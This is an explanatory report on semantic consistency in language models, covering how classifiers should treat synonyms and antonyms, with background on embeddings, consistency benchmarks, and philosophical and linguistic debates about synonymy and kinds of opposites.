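# Semantic consistency in language models: what it means to respect synonyms and antonyms

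## Word relations, embeddings and the two demands of consistency

A language model is semantically consistent if it gives equivalent answers to inputs that mean the same and suitably different answers to inputs that mean the opposite. Synonyms are expressions that share a meaning, at least in some contexts, such as "car" and "automobile", so replacing a word with its synonym should not change a model's answer. Antonyms are words with opposed meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", and replacing a word with its antonym should usually change the answer.

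Suppose a film website runs a classifier, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and feeds it three sentences: "The film was good", "The film was fine" and "The film was bad". They differ only in the last word. Most readers would expect the labels positive, positive and negative. ("Fine" is often cooler praise than "good", so strictly the two are near-synonyms, words that overlap in core meaning but differ in degree or tone. With only two labels to choose from, the difference should not matter.)

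### From text to numbers

A language model predicts the next word, or more precisely the next token (a word or part of a word), from the text before it. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step. The same process can answer questions, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. One can therefore build the review classifier by putting the review in the prompt, asking whether it is positive or negative, and comparing the probabilities of those two words.

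An older approach uses models such as BERT, which learned by guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. Researchers then train such a model further on labelled reviews until it outputs a label directly. Both approaches produce a function, f, that takes a review and returns a label.

A language model computes with numbers, so it represents each word or text as a list of numbers called an embedding. The simplest kind counts how often a word occurs near certain other words. In the Wikipedia counts given by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), an earlier draft of the same textbook, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice, so its list is (442, 8, 2). The list for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670). The word2vec software of 2013 learns lists that are shorter than a full list of counts, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers. It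 starts with random numbers for every word, then works through a large text, moving each word's list towards the lists of nearby words and away from those of randomly drawn words. The individual numbers it learns have no clear interpretation.

Word2vec gives each word a fixed vector, a list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. "Fine" has the same vector in "The film was fine" as in "She paid a fine". Large language models also start from a fixed vector for each token, which the entry *Distributional Semantics* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens to the older word embeddings. The later layers of the network then use the surrounding words to compute context-dependent vectors, so the two uses of "fine" get different ones. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text. One common method, which the developer site indepth.dev describes for search systems,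 is to pool the vectors of all the tokens. The three reviews share three of their four words, which alone will give their pooled vectors a good deal in common.

Embeddings matter for consistency because they let a classifier apply what it learned about one word to others with similar embeddings. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a sentiment classifier that works on bare words needs the same words to appear in training and in use. One that works on embeddings can label a review containing "fine" after training only on reviews containing "good", provided that the two words have similar embeddings. But if the embedding for "bad" is also similar to the one for "good", the classifier may apply the positive label to "bad" as well.

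The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the two lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, suppose the vector for "good" is (2, 2, 1) and the vector for "fine" is (2, −1, 2). Their dot product is 2×2 + 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 4, and each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 4/(3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

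Dividing by the lengths removes an effect of word frequency. Common words have larger counts and therefore longer vectors, so the dot product alone would make them look similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The formula does not link opposite directions to opposite meanings, so antonyms need not score −1. With raw counts the cosine cannot be negative, because no count falls below zero. On their Wikipedia counts, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". These scores sensibly reflect topic but do not measure opposition.

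Counting a word's neighbours is informative about its meaning only if words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This claim is called the distributional hypothesis. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "lawyer" fits far fewer of them. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Both linguists made narrower claims than this slogan suggests. Firth held that a word's habitual neighbours indicate part of its meaning, and Harris held that the structures of form and meaning are similar in some respects but not identical.

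### The two demands

We write x for "The film was good", x' for "The film was fine" and x'' for "The film was bad". To be semantically consistent, f must meet two demands.

- **Invariance:** f(x) = f(x') whenever x' differs from x only in that a synonym has taken the place of a word.
- **Sensitivity:** f(x'') = g(f(x)) whenever x'' differs from x only in that an opposite has taken the place of a word. Here g is a change stated in advance. For the review classifier, g turns positive into negative and negative into positive.

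*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 onwards and found no agreed definition of consistency. Many researchers use "semantic consistency" for invariance alone, as Raj and Rosati (2022) do in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a set of consistency tests for language models, includes both demands, with invariance called "semantic consistency" and sensitivity called "negational consistency".

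Jang and colleagues also set a weaker condition than the formula above, requiring only that the prediction for the opposite input be different, f(x'') ≠ f(x). The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but not for star ratings. A classifier that gives "The film was good" four stars and "The film was bad" five meets the weaker condition, even though its rating moved in the wrong direction. A suitable g for a five-star scale might turn s stars into 6 − s, so that four becomes two. This choice also needs justification, because a film can be neither "good" nor "bad".

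The right g depends on the task as well as on the words. If the task is to decide whether a text is a film review, the correct answer for all three sentences is "yes", and a model that outputs "no" for "The film was bad" is wrong. Jang and colleagues give the example of a sports news sentence about the Tottenham forward Son Heung-min signing a new four-year contract, which is still about sport when negated. They therefore test sensitivity only on some tasks, and within those only on items whose correct answer should change, but they hold that invariance applies to every task.

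Neither demand is enough by itself. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything satisfies invariance perfectly, since no synonym changes its answer, but it always fails sensitivity because no opposite changes its answer either. A classifier that answers "positive" only if it finds the exact word "good" has the reverse problem. It correctly changes its answer when "bad" replaces "good", but it also does so when the replacement is "fine". The table compares these two with a sound classifier and one whose labels are reversed.

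| Classifier | "good" | "fine" | "bad" | Invariance | Sensitivity | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | positive | positive | negative | passes | passes | 3 of 3 |
| Constant answer | positive | positive | positive | passes | fails | 2 of 3 |
| Looks for "good" | positive | negative | negative | fails | passes | 2 of 3 |
| Labels reversed | negative | negative | positive | passes | passes | 0 of 3 |

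Real models have come fairly close to giving the same answer every time. Jang and colleagues tested the smaller version of BERT on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. The model changed its answer in 20.5% of cases when they paraphrased the question, but in only 12.8% when they reversed the question's meaning. The paraphrase score alone would have made the model look tolerably consistent. The comparison between the two tests is rough, since they used different numbers of questions and the reversed set drew only on questions whose original answer was "true". The model is also long out of date.

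### Robustness, accuracy and noise

In machine learning, a system is robust if its output remains stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Semantic consistency is a form of robustness because it concerns how outputs on related inputs compare, so it cannot be judged from a single answer. Jang and colleagues modelled their measure on robust accuracy, a score from research on inputs deliberately altered to mislead a classifier. The sensitivity demand stretches the usual sense of robustness. If robustness required only a stable output, a classifier that always gives the same answer would be the most robust of all. Together, the two demands require the output to change when the meaning of the input changes and to stay the same otherwise.

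Measuring accuracy requires the correct label for every input, but checking consistency requires only knowing how two inputs relate, so it can be done on questions to which nobody knows the answer. High accuracy does not guarantee consistency. Jang and colleagues construct a case with ten items, all with the correct answer "true". On the original wording, the model gets items 1 to 8 right and the last two wrong. On the reworded version, it gets items 3 to 10 right and the first two wrong. Accuracy is 80% both times, but the answers differ on items 1, 2, 9 and 10, so inconsistency is 40%. If the model had missed the same two items both times, accuracy would still have been 80%, but inconsistency would have been zero. High accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is 100% on both versions, because the model then gives the correct answer to every item both times.

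A consistent model can also be wrong, as the classifier with reversed labels is on every review. Novikova and colleagues make the same point about factual errors in language models. Consistent errors can even be informative. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compares a model's answers to the same question in different languages. Matching wrong answers are better evidence than matching correct ones that the model connects the two wordings through their meaning. Correct answers may match only because the training text contained the fact in both languages, and it is harder to explain matching wrong answers this way because the same error would have had to appear in both.

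Random noise can look like inconsistency. A language model's words are usually drawn at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose the review classifier labels "The film was good" as "positive" with probability 0.9. Two runs on that sentence will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the versions with "good" and "fine" then receive different labels in 18% of trials, the synonym may have had no effect. Novikova and colleagues distinguish tests that reword the input from tests that repeat it unchanged. They warn that drawing outputs at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, can inflate apparent inconsistency. Researchers can remove this source of error by directly comparing the probabilities the model gives a label for the two wordings, or by measuring how much more often answers disagree after rewording than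 between repeated runs.

### Meaning, representation and behaviour

Three questions are easy to confuse here: what the words mean, how a model represents them, and how the model behaves. We can study what "good", "fine" and "bad" mean in English without any model. To study how a model represents these words, we examine its embeddings, for example by measuring cosine similarity. The model's behavior is described by f, which we study by running the model on related inputs and comparing the outputs.

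The invented vectors show how far embeddings and behaviour can diverge. "Good" is still (2, 2, 1) and "fine" is still (2, −1, 2), and we add "bad" as (2, 2, −1). The cosine between "good" and "bad" is 7/9, about 0.78, compared with 0.44 between "good" and "fine", so the antonym is the closer neighbour by this measure. A classifier that reads only the third number and answers "positive" when it is above zero still labels all three words correctly and meets both demands. Using the same embeddings, a classifier that reads only the first number, which is 2 in every case, gives all three words the same answer. A high cosine between two antonyms is a reason to test whether a model confuses them, but the test has to use the model's answers.

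If a classifier that rates reviews from one to five stars gives "The film was good" four stars and "The film was fine" three, it violates the invariance demand as written, but many English speakers would make the same distinction. Whether this is a fault in the classifier depends on whether "good" and "fine" are synonyms.

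## Synonymy: when two expressions mean the same

A simple way to test whether two expressions are synonyms is to replace one with the other and see what changes. Under the strictest version of this substitution test, they are synonymous if either can replace the other in every sentence without changing whether the sentence is true. For example, if "Her car is in the garage" is true, then so is "Her automobile is in the garage". Philosophers describe such replacements with Leibniz's phrase *salva veritate*, "with truth preserved".

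*Synonymity* (Linsky, 1967) credits the philosopher Benson Mates with a short argument that replacing a word with a synonym cannot change whether a sentence is true. The argument assumes that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words, and that two sentences with the same meaning are either both true or both false. Replacing a word with a synonym therefore preserves the sentence's meaning, and so its truth. The converse does not follow, because two expressions might be interchangeable for some reason other than sharing a meaning.

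### Same meaning or same facts

Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) contains the best-known examination of the test. His real target was the idea of an analytic statement, one that is true because of what its words mean, whatever the facts are. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, liked this idea because it seemed to explain how we can know some truths without checking them against the world (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Willard Van Orman Quine*).

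Quine compared "No unmarried man is married" with "No bachelor is married". The first is true whatever "man" and "married" mean, as long as "no" and "un-" keep their usual meanings. The second would be false if "bachelor" meant "postman", but it turns into the first if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So we can explain why the second statement is analytic if we can say what a synonym is.

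A dictionary entry does not explain what makes two expressions synonymous. Lexicographers write "unmarried man" next to "bachelor" because they believe that people already use the two expressions with the same meaning. Speaks (2005), in *Quine on the analytic/synthetic distinction*, suggests making this point by noting that dictionaries can contain mistakes. If the entry were what made the words synonymous, it could never be wrong. Quine allowed one exception. When someone introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation, it means the same as the longer expression because its inventor decided that it should.

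Quine found that even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail the substitution test as it stands. A bachelor of arts need not be an unmarried man of arts, and "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" becomes false if "unmarried man" is substituted, because that has twelve. To repair the test, Quine treated "bachelor of arts" and the quoted word as single, indivisible words, and exempted fragments of words from substitution. He admitted that this relies on a notion of "word" that is itself hard to define. Linsky thought the difficulty more serious than Quine did. "Brothers" and "male siblings" are synonyms, but substituting one for the other makes "Dostoevsky wrote *The Brothers Karamazov*" false. Quine's repair would have to treat the title as a single word, and it is not plausible that every book title is one.

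(Anyone who tests a language model needs similar exemptions. If we ask a model how many letters there are in "car", its answer should change when we ask about "automobile".)

Quine also set aside tone and poetic quality, since no two expressions are alike in those respects. He wanted what he called cognitive synonymy, the kind that would turn "No bachelor is married" into a truth of logic. With these exemptions, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" pass, but so do pairs that differ in meaning. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the reverse. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals, which philosophers call having the same extension. If "There are four creatures with a heart in this pond" is true, so is the version with "kidney". Yet the two phrases do not mean the same, and it takes anatomy to discover that they apply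 to the same animals.

We can exclude this pair by allowing sentences that contain "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart is a creature with a heart" is true. Replacing the second "heart" with "kidney" makes the sentence false, because an animal could have had one organ without the other. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is still true, so the test now gives the right result for both pairs.

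Quine objected that this test works only if "necessarily" applies to analytic statements and to nothing else. We would then be explaining synonymy through necessity, necessity through analyticity, and analyticity through synonymy, which he called "not flatly circular, but something like it". Removing "necessarily" doesn't solve the problem, because the test would then count expressions as synonymous when they merely happen to apply to the same things.

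Quine thought that for most purposes we need nothing closer to synonymy than sameness of extension. But the difference between having the same extension and having the same meaning can matter for a consistency test. Suppose a model says that a certain worm has a heart but denies that it has a kidney. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, as Quine supposed, one of those answers is false. But the model may understand both phrases and just not know enough about worms.

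### Beliefs and descriptions

Reports of what people think cause a different problem. In Linsky's example, Jones wants to know whether a bachelor is an unmarried man. If we replace "unmarried man" with "bachelor", we get the claim that Jones wants to know whether a bachelor is a bachelor, which is presumably false.

Mates turned this kind of case into an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed that sentences are synonymous if they are built in the same way out of logically equivalent parts. Let D and D′ be any two different sentences that meet Carnap's condition. In Linsky's account, Mates compared these claims:

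- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that D believes that D.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that D believes that D′.

The first claim is true, but the second is false if even one person has the doubt, and some philosopher probably does. The claims differ only in that D′ has replaced D, so D and D′ are not interchangeable. The same argument works for almost any pair of supposed synonyms, because it requires only one doubter.

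The logician Alonzo Church replied that such a person is confused about what they doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* explains his reply with "lawyer" and "attorney". Imagine a language that has only one word, "shmoyer", for both. A translator would have to report the doubt that lawyers are attorneys as a doubt that shmoyers are shmoyers, and would report a doubt that lawyers are lawyers in exactly the same way. If the translations are correct, there was only ever one doubt. (Church's own example was "fortnight", for which German has no word separate from its phrase for fourteen days.)

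Church accepted the consequence that anyone who doubts that lawyers are attorneys also doubts that lawyers are lawyers. That saves the substitution test, but it fits badly with how people behave. The doubter would agree at once that lawyers are lawyers but hesitate over whether they are attorneys. To predict the doubter's answer, we need to know which word is in the question.

The table shows how the results depend on which sentences we allow into the test.

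| Kind of sentence | "creature with a heart" / "creature with a kidney" | "bachelor" / "unmarried man" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of fact | passes | passes |
| Statement with "necessarily" | fails | passes |
| Report of belief or doubt | fails | disputed: fails for Mates, passes for Church |
| Quotation | fails | fails |

Nelson Goodman concluded in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949) that no two terms have exactly the same meaning. He wanted to explain meaning using only words and the things they apply to, without appealing to beliefs or necessity. "Centaur" and "unicorn" are a difficulty because they differ in meaning even though both apply to nothing. But "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture" apply to different things, so Goodman proposed that two terms have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things both alone and inside longer phrases of this kind.

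This condition is impossible to meet. The phrase "a bachelor that is not an unmarried man" describes nobody, but it is a bachelor-description, just as a drawing of a centaur is a centaur picture. It is not an unmarried-man-description. So "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" apply to different things, and "bachelor" and "unmarried man" therefore differ in meaning. The same argument works for any two terms.

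Goodman accepted this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, it makes synonymy a matter of degree. Two terms separated only by contrived phrases like this one are more alike in meaning than "centaur" and "unicorn", which ordinary phrases also separate. *A reconception of meaning* argues that the proof in effect allows quotation into the test, which Goodman had ruled out. This objection seems fair, since the phrase is a bachelor-description because it contains the word "bachelor". But Goodman's view that meanings can be more or less alike does not depend on the proof.

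### What ordinary usage can settle

If no two expressions are synonymous, then every entry in every dictionary of synonyms is wrong, which Linsky found hard to believe. Grice and Strawson (1956) made a more general case against Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma*. They first argued that philosophers largely agree about which statements to call analytic, including statements they have never seen. When people agree on how to apply a pair of words to an open-ended list of new cases, the words must mark some difference.

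They also thought Quine's position had consequences he could hardly want. If it makes no sense to say that two expressions mean the same, it makes no sense to call a translation correct. It even becomes hard to say that a sentence has a meaning, because if it has one, we can ask what it means, and two sentences will be synonymous whenever every true answer for one is also a true answer for the other.

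Grice and Strawson traced the mistake to Quine's standard for defining "synonymous". He seemed to want a strict definition that avoided "analytic", "necessarily" and every other word in the same family. Few words could meet this standard. We cannot easily define "morally wrong" without using "blameworthy" or a similar word, but nobody concludes that "morally wrong" is meaningless.

We can still explain words like "synonymous" informally, as Grice and Strawson did with an example. Suppose someone tells you that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a difficult piece of logic. You would not believe it, but a sufficiently impressive performance by the child could change your mind. Now suppose someone tells you that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is literally true. You would not know what you were being asked to believe. The contrast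 between failing to believe and failing to understand gives a learner some idea of what is impossible because of meaning, without using any of the words in Quine's circle.

Grice and Strawson also objected to Quine's exception for abbreviations. Quine said he understood synonymy when someone creates it by decision. They compared him to a man who understands what it is for two things to fit together only when someone made one to fit the other.

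Goodman had already rejected the first of these points in a 1947 letter. He wrote that he could not tell, even case by case, whether a sentence was analytic, so he had no rough understanding for a definition to make precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as undermining the reply to Quine. I think the objection is weaker than that, because other people might widely agree on which sentences are analytic even though Goodman was unsure. We could measure their agreement by asking them.

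Quine's argument does not challenge sameness of extension or stipulated abbreviations, so a tester can still use both. No one has met his demand for a noncircular definition of synonymy. Grice and Strawson did not claim to, and they agreed that a more illuminating general account would be worth having, but they defended the practice of judging that two expressions mean the same. Someone writing an invariance test can therefore rely on the judgements of competent speakers, but has no formula to replace them.

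### Near-synonyms

Linguists and lexicographers mostly assume that exact synonyms are rare. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, define absolute synonyms as words that can replace each other in any context without any change in truth, effect or meaning. They expect to find them mostly among technical terms and dialect variants, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck", and even there the choice of word affects the style. The linguist D. A. Cruse wrote in 1986 that "natural languages abhor absolute synonyms just as nature abhors a vacuum". When two words do mean exactly the same thing, one tends to fall out of use or acquire a new shade of meaning.

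Edmonds and Hirst report that Cruse divided the remaining cases in two. Cognitive synonyms, such as "violin" and "fiddle", can replace each other without changing the conditions under which a sentence is true, though the style or the speaker's attitude may change. Replacing a word with a near-synonym, which Cruse called a plesionym, changes the truth conditions but keeps the meaning similar. "Misty" and "foggy" are near-synonyms because a morning can be misty without being foggy.

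Edmonds and Hirst use "near-synonym" for both groups, and sort the differences between such words into four broad kinds:

- **Denotation:** a lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, but someone may tell an untruth out of ignorance.
- **Style:** "inebriated" is more formal than "drunk".
- **Attitude:** "daddy" expresses more intimacy than "father".
- **Combination with other words:** people pass away, but cattle only die.

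They doubt that Cruse's line between the two groups can be drawn once and for all, because it depends on the level of detail at which we describe meanings, which they call granularity. A coarse enough description makes any two words synonyms, since every word stands for a "thing", while a finer one might always reveal another difference, perhaps even between "violin" and "fiddle". In practice, they suggest looking for concepts that several languages express and treating a language's words for one such concept as near-synonyms.

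### Three hard pairs

Edmonds and Hirst treat the difference between "slim" and "skinny" as one of attitude, with "slim" a compliment, "skinny" a criticism and "thin" neutral. That would make "slim" and "skinny" cognitive synonyms. But "She is slim but not skinny" sounds sensible, which suggests that "skinny" may also mean thinner. If so, the two words differ in degree, as "misty" and "foggy" do. Speakers could reasonably disagree about this, but for many tasks it makes no difference. A program that checks whether a witness described a suspect as overweight should answer "no" for both words, though one that checks whether the witness was being rude should probably treat them differently.

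"Big" and "large" are interchangeable in "a big house", but "my big sister" normally means my elder sister, while "my large sister" can only be about her size. If my elder sister is small, replacing "big" with "large" turns a true sentence into a false one. We could follow Quine and treat "big sister" as a single word. Or we could say that "big" has two senses, and that "large" is a synonym of only one of them. But we recognise the second sense because "big sister" means the same as "elder sister", so we have to judge synonymy before we can test for it by substitution. The replacement may also add a meaning, since a word in a context that is not normal for it may evoke a special one (Edmonds, 1996, *Evoking Meaning by Choosing the Right Words*). Many listeners would hear "my large sister" as a pointed remark about her weight.

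Whether "physician" and "doctor" mean the same depends more on the setting. On a packet of tablets, "Ask your doctor" and "Ask your physician" give the same advice, though the second is a little more formal. In a history department, "We employ twelve doctors" may be true when "We employ twelve physicians" is false, because the doctors have doctorates in history. British speakers often use "physician" only for doctors who are not surgeons. Mates's problem also arises here, since a child who knows only the word "doctor" may want to see a doctor and have no idea what a physician is.

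### Naming the context and the purpose

Each of these pairs is interchangeable in some contexts but not in all. Linsky reports that philosophers who studied ordinary language concluded much the same. They held that we call terms synonymous "for certain purposes", and that the terms need to be interchangeable only in the contexts that matter to the discussion. In *A Puzzle about Responses and Congruence of Meaning*, Suppes (1984) proposed a hierarchy of relations of likeness in meaning instead of a single fixed relation of synonymy, because individual people respond differently to any two words.

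Let C be the set of sentences that a consistency test covers, and let t(x) be the correct answer to the test's task for the sentence x. Two expressions are interchangeable for that task in C if t(x) = t(x′) for every x in C that contains the first expression, where x′ is x with the second expression in place of the first. If C contains every English sentence and the task is to say whether a sentence is true, this is the same as the strict test, and perhaps no pair passes it. Many pairs pass with a narrower C or a less detailed set of answers.

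An invariance claim therefore has to name both the context and the purpose. The claim that "good" and "fine" are synonyms is too vague to test. It is specific enough to test or dispute if it says that, in film reviews of the form "The film was good", replacing "good" with "fine" should not change whether the review counts as positive or negative. The claim has to specify the form because a reviewer may also write that the film was "a good hour too long", where "fine" makes no sense.

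The claim about positive and negative labels does not apply to star ratings, which make finer distinctions. The classifier that gave "good" four stars and "fine" three is inconsistent only if the two reviews deserve the same number of stars, which they probably do not.

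## Antonymy: the kinds of opposite and what follows from each

Sensitivity tests need to specify the kind of opposite as well as the context and purpose. If a model answers "no" to "Is the fish alive?", it should answer "yes" to "Is the fish dead?" But if it answers "no" to "Is the soup hot?", it need not answer "yes" to "Is the soup cold?", because the soup may be lukewarm.

### Four kinds of opposite

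Cruse and another linguist, John Lyons, distinguished several kinds of opposite. They used "antonym" only for pairs like "hot" and "cold", but this report uses it for every kind. Four kinds matter most for testing a model.

Complementaries, such as "dead" and "alive", divide a domain into two parts with nothing left over. Every whole number, for example, is either even or odd. This holds only within the domain, since 7.5 is neither even nor odd and a teapot is neither dead nor alive. "Not alive" therefore implies "dead" only for things that can live and die.

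Gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", apply to two regions of a scale with a gap between them. Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector (2017), in *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, describe the gap with two thresholds. For a person of height h:

tall: h > θ_tall  short: h < θ_short  with θ_short < θ_tall

If adult men under 170 cm counted as short and those over 183 cm counted as tall, a man of 176 cm would be neither. "Short" therefore entails "not tall", but the reverse does not hold. The thresholds also depend on the comparison group, so a man who is tall for an accountant may be short for a basketball player.

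"The fish is alive" and "The fish is dead" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false.

Converses, such as "buy" and "sell", describe the same relation from opposite ends. "Anna sold the car to Ben" and "Ben bought the car from Anna" imply each other, so replacing "sold" with "bought" preserves the meaning as long as Anna and Ben also change places. Replacing only the verb gives "Anna bought the car from Ben", which describes a different sale and could also be true if Anna later bought the car back. Extra words can break the equivalence. For example, "Anna reluctantly sold the car to Ben" does not imply "Ben reluctantly bought the car from Anna".

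Gradable antonyms become converses when we use them to compare two things. "The soup is hotter than the tea" is true exactly when "The tea is colder than the soup" is true. So the right test for "hot" and "cold" depends on the sentence they are in.

Reversives, such as "tie" and "untie", describe changes in opposite directions. "Priya tied the lace" and "Priya untied the lace" are both true if she did one after the other, and both false if she never touched it. So "Priya did not tie the lace" does not imply "Priya untied the lace". The resulting states are complementary, however, because a lace that is not tied is untied.

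| Kind | Example pair | Both true? | Both false? | What follows from denying the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementaries | "The fish is alive" / "The fish is dead" | no | no | The fish is dead |
| Gradable antonyms | "The soup is hot" / "The soup is cold" | no | yes | Nothing about "cold": the soup may be lukewarm |
| Converses, participants exchanged | "Anna sold it to Ben" / "Ben bought it from Anna" | yes, always together | yes, always together | Ben did not buy it from Anna |
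| Reversives | "Priya tied it" / "Priya untied it" | yes, at different times | yes | Nothing about "untied it": she may have left it alone |

*Semantics*, a page of university course notes, gives a minimal condition for two antonyms A and B: nothing can be both at the same time. This fits the first two kinds well, but it fits converses only if we keep the participants fixed, because Anna can be both a parent and a child, though not of the same person.

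Word pairs do not always fall neatly into one class. In *When Similarity Becomes Opposition*, Santus, Lu and colleagues (2015) report a classification, based on Cruse's, that puts "hot" and "cold" in one class and "long" and "short" in another. They also note that native speakers do not always agree on which pairs are opposites.

Even the line between contraries and contradictories is blurred. For *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms* (2018), Aina, Bernardi and Fernández each labelled the same adjective pairs as contrary, contradictory or unclear. Their agreement was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the difficulty comes from words like "half-dead", which suggest a middle ground even between "dead" and "alive". Aina and colleagues concluded that the distinction may be a matter of degree. The distinction still affects how people interpret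 negation. Aina and colleagues report that people in Fraenkel and Schul's (2008) experiments took "not dead" to be closer to "alive" than "not small" was to "large".

### Alike in every respect but one

The four kinds of opposite differ greatly, but the linguist Lynne Murphy proposed a principle common to all of them in her dissertation, *In opposition to an organized lexicon*. On her account, antonyms form a pair, share every property relevant in the context except one, and describe incompatible conditions.

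A word's opposite depends on which properties are relevant in the context. The opposite of "old" is "young" for a person but "new" for a car. Context can even turn near-synonyms into opposites. In an example that Santus and colleagues take from the literature, someone calls a thing "not simply very good, but excellent". The speaker is contrasting "very good" with "excellent", although the two are alike for most purposes.

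Murphy concluded that relations between words follow from general principles of thought, so speakers need not store them as part of their language. Speakers may well memorise familiar pairs like "hot" and "cold", but according to her later book, *Semantic Relations and the Lexicon*, these count as antonyms only if the principle of contrast also produces them. Murphy eventually explained all such relations by a single idea, minimal relevant difference in context. For synonyms, the word differs while the meaning stays the same.

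This account explains why an antonym resembles a synonym more than a random word does. We can describe "big" by four properties: it is an adjective, it is gradable, it concerns size, and it applies to the upper end of the scale. "Large" has all four, "small" has three, "punctual" has two and "Tuesday" has none. If we measure likeness by counting shared properties, "small" is much closer to "big" than most words are. Cruse called this combination of similarity and difference a paradox. Santus and colleagues point out that "giant" and "dwarf" can both describe people, trees or galaxies, and differ only in size.

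A model could therefore learn most of what there is to know about "big" and "small" and still miss the one property that should change its answer. (The same likeness helps to explain why antonyms often have similar embeddings.)

The weak point of Murphy's account is the word "relevant". Any two words differ in many ways, including their length and history, and the principle gives no independent way to decide which differences are relevant. We can easily choose the relevant properties once we know that two words are opposites.

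Murphy also argued that dividing these relations into subtypes misses what they have in common. That may be right for explaining how people recognise opposites. But a tester needs the subtypes, because knowing that two words differ minimally is not enough to work out what follows from denying one of them.

### Why "not happy" often means "unhappy"

"Happy" and "unhappy" are usually treated as contraries, because a person can be neither. Strictly, then, "The professor is not happy with the essay" leaves open whether she dislikes it or has no strong feelings, though most students would assume she dislikes it.

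The linguist Laurence Horn called this inference negative strengthening. The listener takes "not A" to mean the opposite of A, but this is not an entailment, because a speaker can cancel it. Ruytenbeek and colleagues quote a hotel review that describes the rooms as "not large, but not small either", which is coherent. They contrast it with a speaker who says that her bedroom is not large and that she spends little time in it because she dislikes small rooms. We have to take "not large" as "small" to follow her reasoning.

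The inference is weaker in the other direction. "The professor is not unhappy with the essay" usually suggests something less than "The professor is happy with the essay". Linguists describe the difference in terms of polarity, which side of an opposition a word takes. Mazzarella and Gotzner (2021), in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*, list three ways to identify the positive member of a pair:

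- It names the more desirable condition, as "happy" does.
- It gives its name to the scale, as "interesting" does for the scale of interest.
- It is the unmarked form, while the negative word often carries a prefix such as "un-".

These criteria usually agree. An exception is "cheap", which is usually more desirable than "expensive" but applies to the lower end of the price scale.

Horn explained negative strengthening through politeness. Calling someone's essay bad may offend them, so the speaker says it is not good and relies on the listener to infer that it is bad. Praise rarely offends, so a speaker who thinks the essay is good can say so. If she says "not bad" instead, the listener has no reason to assume that she means "good".

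Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed an influential theory of politeness, noticed some apparent exceptions. Suppose John has just been arrested as a spy. Someone who says "John is not an enemy of mine" may well mean that John is a friend, because admitting the friendship is risky. They took such cases to support the politeness explanation, since whether negating a word implies its opposite depends on whether the opposite is risky to say outright.

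Mazzarella and Gotzner tested this explanation in two experiments designed to separate a word's polarity from the social risk of using it. They found that the asymmetry came from polarity, not social risk. In an earlier study, they had found that listeners strengthen negated adjectives more when they have more power over the speaker, whether the adjective is positive or negative. Politeness therefore seems to affect how strongly people draw the inference, but it does not explain why "not happy" and "not unhappy" behave differently.

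Manfred Krifka proposed another explanation in *Negated Antonyms* (2007). In his account, one threshold divides the whole scale between "happy" and "unhappy", so strictly everyone is one or the other. This departs from the usual view that the two words are contraries. But speakers do not know exactly where the threshold lies, so they use either word only for clear cases, which leaves an apparent gap in the middle.

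If the two words are contradictories, "not happy" should mean "unhappy" and "not unhappy" should mean "happy". Krifka adds that when a speaker uses a phrase much more complicated than an available alternative, the listener infers that she means something different. Hénot-Mortier's *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, which also tests language models on this inference, sets out the remaining steps. Krifka assumes that every negative adjective contains a negation, visible in "unhappy" and hidden in "short", so we can compare how complicated the phrases are by counting their negations.

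| Phrase | Negations | Equivalent single word | Negations in that word | Predicted interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not happy" | 1 | "unhappy" | 1 | unhappy |
| "not unhappy" | 2 | "happy" | 0 | something weaker than happy |
| "not tall" | 1 | "short" | 1, hidden | short |
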